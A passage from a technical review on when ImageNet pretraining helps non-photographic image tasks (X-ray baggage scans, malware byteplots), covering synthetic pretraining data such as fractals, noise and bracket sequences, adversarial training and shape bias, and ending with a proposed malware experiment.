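Both baggage studies started from pretrained weights rather than random ones, so they show that ImageNet features are useful for baggage but not how much pretraining adds. *Automated X-ray Image Analysis for Cargo Security* (2016) pointed out this gap soon after the first study. It suggested adding artificial threats to real scans to produce enough images to train a network from scratch.

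Sandia National Laboratories' *Convolutional Neural Networks for Automatic Threat Detection in X-ray Images* (2017) compares how accurately three networks detected explosives with and without pretraining, after training on about 6,000 baggage images. Morris, Goodman and Chien (2017), in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Automatic Threat Detection in Security X-Rays*, also measured how well the networks located the explosive. They covered one small area of the scan at a time, recorded how the network's output changed, and scored the resulting map against the true location, with 1 meaning a perfect match.

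| Network | Accuracy, random start | Accuracy, ImageNet start | Location score, random start | Location score, ImageNet start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 85.3% | 87.2% | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Xception | 86.3% | 87.6% | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| VGG19 | 88.7% | 90.6% | 0.05 | 0.24 |

Pretraining raised accuracy by one to two points when Morris and colleagues combined two views of each bag. VGG19 did slightly worse with pretraining when it used a single view. They warn that the collection contains repeated scans, so some test bags may have had near-copies in the training set.

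It is unclear whether pretraining raises or lowers accuracy. According to Akcay and Breckon, the team's final paper found that randomly initialised networks were more accurate, but pretrained ones were still better at locating explosives. They attribute the randomly initialised networks' poor localisation to overfitting on a small collection. Pretraining therefore improves localisation more consistently than accuracy, although even the best localisation score, 0.24, is low.

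Explosives have no fixed shape, so they are a good test of the texture argument. The Sandia researchers expected networks to rely on the scan's equivalents of colour and texture. If ImageNet weights mainly supplied useful texture filters, pretraining should have clearly helped here. The team also generated images that strongly activated individual filters, and judged that networks trained from scratch responded more to patterns and texture than fine-tuned ones did. This observation is informal, but it is the opposite of what one would expect if pretraining passed on a reliance on texture.

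### Resemblance to photographs as a predictor

Resemblance to photographs did not predict how well object pretraining transferred to these two tasks. In steganalysis, where the target images are photographs, it gave SRNet a higher error rate than starting from random weights in most tests. Frozen ImageNet features were enough to find most guns in baggage scans, despite the scans' artificial colours and transparent objects.

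It is probably more useful to ask whether ImageNet training and the network's first layers preserve the signal in an image. Resizing and downsampling preserve a gun's outline but may erase a change of one grey level. To check this before choosing a network, one can shrink the target images in steps and train a small network from a random start at each size. If accuracy falls at the first step, a standard ImageNet network will likely need changes to its early layers. Mitu's malware images passed such a test down to 8 by 8 pixels, though near-duplicate files made that task unusually easy.

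Two tasks are too few to establish a rule, especially as the baggage studies disagree about whether pretraining improves accuracy. The COMPASS-XP dataset would allow a more direct test of the effect of appearance. Akcay and Breckon describe it as 1,901 pairs of images, each pairing an X-ray scan with a photograph of the same object, with objects from 369 ImageNet classes. Training the same network on the scans and on the photographs, from random and from ImageNet weights, would show how much of the gain from pretraining depends on the images looking like photographs, because the objects are the same in both sets.

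## Changing what the network is pretrained on

If a network classifies byteplots well because of texture it learned from photographs, pretraining it on images with different textures or weakening its preference for texture should change the result. Researchers have varied the pretraining images, the target images and the network's texture bias, but the targets were mostly photographs.

### Pretraining on fractals

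Kataoka, Okayasu and colleagues (2021), in *Pre-training without Natural Images*, pretrained a ResNet-50 on fractals, which a program draws from a few equations. Each fractal has between two and eight rules, and each rule moves a point (x, y) to a new position:

x′ = ax + by + e

y′ = cx + dy + f

The program chooses the six numbers in each rule at random between −1 and 1. It picks a rule at random, applies it to a starting point, marks the result, and repeats this from the new point about 200,000 times. The marks can form a shape like a leaf. Each set of rules defines one class, and multiplying one of its numbers by a factor between 0.2 and 1.8 gives other images of that class. The images therefore don't need to be labeled by hand.

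After the network had learned to name 1,000 or 10,000 such classes, the team fine-tuned it on other collections. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Target images | Random start | Fractals, 1,000 classes | Fractals, 10,000 classes | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 87.6 | 93.4 | 94.1 | 96.8 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 62.7 | 75.7 | 77.3 | 84.6 |
| Pascal VOC 2012 (objects) | 58.9 | 58.9 | 73.6 | 85.8 |
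| Places365 (scenes) | 49.9 | 49.5 | 50.8 | 50.3 |
| ImageNet | 76.1 | 70.3 | 71.5 | – |
| Omniglot (handwritten characters) | 1.1 | 20.9 | 29.2 | 17.5 |

On the first three collections, pretraining on the larger set of fractals gave 55% to 71% of the gain from pretraining on ImageNet, so much of the benefit of pretraining doesn't require photographs. Both gains may be overestimated, because the randomly initialised network used the same settings as the pretrained ones. On ImageNet, which has plenty of training images, the network pretrained on fractals finished 4.6 points below the randomly initialised one.

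On Omniglot, the collection least like photographs, pretraining on fractals beat pretraining on ImageNet by 11.7 points. The randomly initialised network hardly learned the task, so it is not a usable control, but the comparison between fractals and photographs still holds. Handwritten characters are lines on a plain background with almost no texture, so this result may not extend to byteplots.

Adding fine detail to the fractals, without changing the rules that define them, raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 66.1% to 72.0%. The program drew a random pattern of 3 by 3 pixels at each position instead of a single dot.

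Kataoka and colleagues also tried Perlin noise, a cloudy random pattern that has texture but almost no contours, and Bézier curves, smooth lines with almost no texture. With about a thousand classes of each, Perlin noise gave the better result on CIFAR-100 (71.1% against 68.1%). On 100 ImageNet classes it gave 79.7%, compared with 73.0% for the curves and 75.3% for a random start. This is some evidence that texture is more useful than contours for photographs, but the noise and the curves also fill different amounts of the picture.

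*Scaling Backwards* (2024) reports that pretraining on 1,000 fractal images works about as well as pretraining on the full collection of a million, and sometimes better.

### Noise with the statistics of photographs

Baradad, Wulff and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to See by Looking at Noise*, compared many kinds of generated image. The simplest are "dead leaves", made by placing circles, triangles and rectangles of random sizes at random positions until they cover the image.

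Other pretraining images are noise that shares some statistics with photographs. In a photograph, the strength of a pattern falls roughly in proportion to 1/f, where f is the number of cycles across the image, so coarse patterns are stronger than fine ones. Edge filters also give outputs near zero over most of a photograph and large outputs in a few places. The team made noise with one or both of these properties, and sometimes with more natural colours.

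Another set of images comes from StyleGAN, a network designed to generate realistic pictures. The researchers left it untrained, with random weights and small edge filters, and it produced swirling abstract patterns.

They pretrained a small network on about 105,000 images of each kind, without labels, by teaching it to match different crops of the same image. They then froze it and trained a simple classifier on its features. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

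| Task | Untrained network | Dead leaves | Photograph-like noise | Untrained StyleGAN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ImageNet classes | 21 | 39 | 40 | 43 | 60 |
| Photographs of textures | 16 | 35 | 36 | 40 | 51 |
| Aerial scenes | 38 | 66 | 60 | 64 | 73 |
| Satellite images | 69 | 86 | 85 | 88 | 90 |
| Lymph-node tissue | 74 | 79 | 79 | 81 | 80 |
| House numbers | 38 | 45 | 42 | 52 | 44 |
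| Horizontal position of a simple shape | 29 | 19 | 25 | 22 | 15 |

Pretraining on ImageNet has a large lead on photographs of objects and textures, a small lead on satellite images, and none on tissue images. On house numbers, pretraining on StyleGAN images did eight points better than pretraining on ImageNet. On the shape-position task, an untrained network did best and the ImageNet network did worst, perhaps because ImageNet training favours features that ignore position. Such features would also be a disadvantage on byteplots.

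Frozen random filters are a weak baseline, so the table is only useful for comparing sources of features with each other. It doesn't show how much any of them improves on a network trained from scratch.

A network pretrained on noise that copies only the strength of coarse and fine patterns scored 31% on the ImageNet classes, as did one pretrained on noise that copies only edge-filter statistics. On photographs of textures, the first network scored 28% and the second 35%. Changing the texture of the pretraining images can therefore change how well a network recognises textures without changing how well it recognises objects. If malware classification depends on texture in the same way, the noise that copies edge-filter statistics should also be better for pretraining on byteplots.

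The gap to photographs was wider with a ResNet-50 and 1.3 million images of each kind. A classifier on frozen features reached 67.5% accuracy on ImageNet when the network was pretrained on ImageNet photographs, 40.1% with a mixture of four synthetic sources, 23.9% with fractals and 4.4% with an untrained network. Baradad and colleagues found that the synthetic images most similar to the target images generally gave the best results, and that variety mattered as well as realism.

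In *Shaping Useful Noise*, Choi, Torralba and colleagues (2026) propose a more specific measure of similarity. They use a model of ImageNet photographs that assigns each image a probability. The probabilities of photographs vary widely, from high for simple scenes to low for densely textured ones. The measure compares this whole range with that of a synthetic collection, on a scale from 0, for a perfect match, to 0.5.

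The team pretrained a small vision transformer on each of nine synthetic sources and fine-tuned it on ImageNet. On the measure of how closely a source matches photographs, where lower is closer, pure pixel noise had the worst possible score, 0.5, and gave 52.3% accuracy. Perlin noise (0.427) gave 55.4%, fractals (0.426) gave 56.7%, and pictures from a diffusion model (0.088) gave 59.6%. For frozen features, the rank correlation between the measure and accuracy was −0.87, so a closer match usually meant better transfer. The most successful sources were generators trained on real images. Because the measure uses photographs as its reference, applying it to malware would require a probability model of byteplots.

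### Pretraining without any images

A network can even gain from pretraining data that contains no texture, edges or colour. In *Can You Learn to See Without Images?*, Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained vision transformers on sequences of nested brackets, such as ([]){}, with 64 kinds of bracket. They hid half of the closing brackets, and the network had to fill them in. It received each bracket as a fixed random list of numbers instead of an image patch. The researchers then discarded this input layer and trained the network on photographs as usual.

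| Start | ImageNet accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 77.5% | 68.5% |
| Fractals, same number of examples | 78.1% | 64.6% |
| Brackets | 79.2% | 72.0% |

Training on the brackets took up 1% of the training budget for the ImageNet result. The brackets outperformed the fractals on both collections, although Kataoka and colleagues trained on fractals for much longer than this short warm-up allowed.

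In controls on CIFAR-100, shuffling each bracket sequence, which keeps the symbols but destroys the nesting, lowered accuracy to 67.2%, below the random start. Shuffling the learned weights within each layer, which keeps their scale but destroys what they compute, gave 69.5%. By this measure, scale accounts for 1.0 of the 3.5 points gained. Copying only the last four of the 12 layers gave 71.7%, compared with 68.9% for the first four. Visual filters are usually most reusable in the early layers, so the network seems to have learned something else from the brackets, perhaps how to relate distant parts of its input.

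Shinnick, Internò and colleagues (*Procedural Core*, 2026) compress this warm-up into a network of about a million weights, then copy those weights repeatedly to fill an 85-million-weight transformer. Average ImageNet accuracy over three runs rose from 77.6% to 79.8%. A simpler method, which sets some of the weights by formula to imitate trained transformers, reached 79.5%. That 0.3-point difference is smaller than the variation between runs of either method. A similar small network, trained for language models, lowered a standard measure of prediction error by about 4% on both English text and code.

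These results weaken one step in the argument from texture, because a gain that disappears when the weights are shuffled may not come from visual filters, let alone texture filters. But the experiments used only transformers, while most malware studies use convolutional networks. Photographs also still contribute far more than brackets. A larger transformer pretrained on ImageNet reached 87.5% on CIFAR-100 after fine-tuning, and 89.2% when it was pretrained on brackets before ImageNet.

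### Destroying the objects in the target images

In their shuffling experiments, Neyshabur and colleagues left the pretraining alone and damaged the target images. The squares they shuffled ranged from the whole image (224 by 224 pixels, so no shuffling) down to single pixels. In the most extreme version, they also shuffled red, green and blue values separately. At each size they trained one network from ImageNet weights and one from random weights, without the usual random crops and flips. They measured the relative gain:

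relative gain = (pretrained accuracy − random-start accuracy) / pretrained accuracy

If the pretrained network scores 60% and the other 45%, the gap is 15 points, and the relative gain is 25% of the pretrained network's score. If shuffling lowers the scores to 20% and 15%, the gap shrinks to five points, but the relative gain is still 25%.

Both networks became less accurate as the squares shrank. The relative gain fell for photographs and clip art but did not fall steadily for sketches. Pretrained networks kept most of their training speed. When the squares were single pixels, only the pixel values were left, so neither texture nor shape could explain any remaining benefit.

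Neyshabur and colleagues attribute the faster training on shuffled images to low-level statistics of the pixel values, but the scale of the pretrained weights could also explain it. Starting from random weights of the same scale would have distinguished between the two explanations.

The team also measured the distance between the weights of trained networks. For clip art, it was 178 between two fine-tuned networks and 822 between two networks trained from random weights, so fine-tuned networks remain close to their common starting point. In malware experiments, several fine-tuning runs from one pretrained network may therefore give similar results but be poor evidence of how another network pretrained on the same images would perform.

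### Weakening the preference for texture

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered slightly to make a network misclassify it. Adversarial training protects against this by training on the altered images. For each image x with label y, an algorithm searches for the small change δ that increases the network's error L the most, and training then adjusts the weights θ to reduce that error:

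min over θ of the average of [ max over |δ| ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

The limit ε sets how much an image may be changed. An ε of 3, spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, changes each value by about two of 256 levels.

Adversarial training also changes which cue a network relies on. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) tested three architectures on the cue-conflict images of Geirhos and colleagues. With an ε of 3, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 22% to 70%. The shape bias of AlexNet and GoogLeNet rose from about 25% to 65%.

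*Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) compared adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones on 12 datasets. The adversarially trained networks were usually less accurate on ImageNet but often transferred better. The table shows some of the accuracies, each averaged over ten runs.

| Target | Frozen, ordinary | Frozen, adversarial | Fine-tuned, ordinary | Fine-tuned, adversarial |
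|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.3% | 95.5% | 97.7% | 98.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.1% | 81.2% | 86.2% | 89.2% |
| Cars | 44.5% | 51.4% | 91.4% | 91.4% |
| Aircraft | 38.5% | 44.2% | 86.2% | 86.3% |
| Textures | 70.3% | 70.4% | 76.1% | 77.1% |
| Flowers | 91.8% | 92.1% | 97.1% | 96.9% |
| Average of all 12 | 68.5% | 73.6% | 86.6% | 87.3% |

The average gain was 5.1 points with frozen features and 0.8 after fine-tuning. Fine-tuned accuracy rose on nine of the 12 collections, and eight of those gains were statistically significant. More than half of the frozen gain comes from the two CIFAR collections, whose images are 32 pixels wide and become blurry when enlarged. Salman and colleagues shrank the images in the other collections to that size and enlarged them again. Results on those collections then varied with ε in almost the same way as CIFAR's, so low resolution seems to explain part of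 the advantage.

The row for textures is the most relevant to malware. On photographs of textures, the adversarially trained networks did as well as the standard ones with frozen features and slightly better after fine-tuning. They should have done worse if a preference for texture made ImageNet features good at describing texture.

Chen and colleagues measured shape bias only at an ε of 3, the best value for CIFAR-10. For ten of the other datasets, including one of textures, values about ten times smaller tended to work better. Networks with such mild adversarial training may still be biased towards texture.

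Adversarial training changes a network's filters and units as well as its preference for texture. Chen and colleagues found that edge filters in the first layer were often black and white instead of coloured. The filters of AlexNet and GoogLeNet also became much smoother, which blocks pixel noise, while ResNet-50's became slightly less smooth on average. Individual units responded more to simple textures and colours, even though the networks classified images by shape.

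Filters without colour could help with byteplots, which are grey, but a network trained to ignore small changes may miss a difference of one grey level, which can separate two machine instructions. Salman and colleagues make a similar point with an imaginary task in which a single pixel determines the class. If the classes differ by less than ε at that pixel, a network trained to ignore changes that small can't tell them apart.

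Training on Stylized-ImageNet is a more direct way to weaken texture bias. Salman and colleagues found that, on every dataset they compared, adversarially trained networks transferred better than networks trained on Stylized-ImageNet. Since training on Stylized-ImageNet also produces a strong shape bias, shape bias alone is unlikely to explain why adversarially trained networks transfer well.

### The missing malware experiment

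No published study appears to have compared texture-biased, shape-biased, synthetic-image and random initial weights on the same malware images. Lokhande and colleagues compared ImageNet features with a malware-trained network, and Abouelkhaire and colleagues compared ImageNet weights with random ones, but neither team varied the pretraining images or the bias toward texture or shape.

MalNet-Image Tiny would suit the experiment because it has a fixed public split and scores well below the maximum. ResNet-50 is a sensible network, since researchers have already trained it on ordinary and stylised photographs, with adversarial training, and on several kinds of synthetic image. The experiment would need seven starts:

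1. Random weights.
2. Random weights with the scale of the ImageNet weights.
3. Ordinary ImageNet weights, which favour texture.
4. Stylized-ImageNet weights, which favour shape.
5. Adversarially trained ImageNet weights with an ε of 3, which also favour shape.
6. Weights pretrained on Perlin noise.
7. Weights pretrained on Bézier curves.

All the pretraining should use labels and about a million images, so that the sources don't also differ in training method or number of images. The researchers should use the validation images to tune the learning rate separately for each starting point. They should also measure the shape bias of the three ImageNet networks before fine-tuning, to check that it differs between them.

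Ideally, each source would have three separately pretrained networks with four fine-tuning runs from each, and each of the two random starts would have 12 runs. If the runs behaved as if they were independent and had a standard deviation of 0.8 macro-F1 points, the difference between two 12-run averages would have a standard deviation of about 0.33 points, so a true difference of one point would be fairly easy to detect.

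That may not be sensitive enough on the full collection, where ImageNet weights added only 1.2 and 1.7 points in total. The team should therefore train separately on all 61,201 training images, a quarter of them (about 15,300) and a twentieth (about 3,060), with the 43 types in the same proportions each time. The smallest set would have only about four images of the rarest type, but differences between starting weights are likely to be largest there.

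| Source of the gain from pretraining | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Texture filters | Ordinary ImageNet beats both shape-biased starts, and Perlin noise beats Bézier curves |
| Contour filters | Both shape-biased starts beat ordinary ImageNet, and Bézier curves beat Perlin noise |
| Simple edge and stripe filters | All five pretrained starts score about the same and beat the scale-only start |
| Scale of the weights | The scale-only start matches the pretrained ones, and all of them beat ordinary random weights |
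| No lasting gain | All seven starts reach the same score, though some may train faster |

The two comparisons in the first row are more informative together than separately. Stylized-ImageNet weights could do badly because repainted photographs are harder to learn from, and pretraining on Bézier curves could do badly because the curves leave most of the image empty, but it is less likely that both would do badly for unrelated reasons. If pretraining on Perlin noise did as well as ordinary ImageNet, texture might still be what transfers, but it would not have to come from photographs.

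Seven sets of starting weights make 21 pairs, and about one pair would differ significantly at the usual 5% level by chance even if the starting weights made no difference. The researchers should therefore name the few comparisons that matter before training anything.

Two further tests would make the result easier to interpret. The first is to cut the byteplots into squares of 32 by 32 pixels and shuffle them, which would remove the layout but keep most of the fine texture. If the advantage of ImageNet pretraining came from texture, it should remain after this shuffle and disappear when single pixels are shuffled instead. The second is to keep whole families out of the training set, for types that contain several families. Otherwise, test files closely related to the training files could hide differences between the starting weights.
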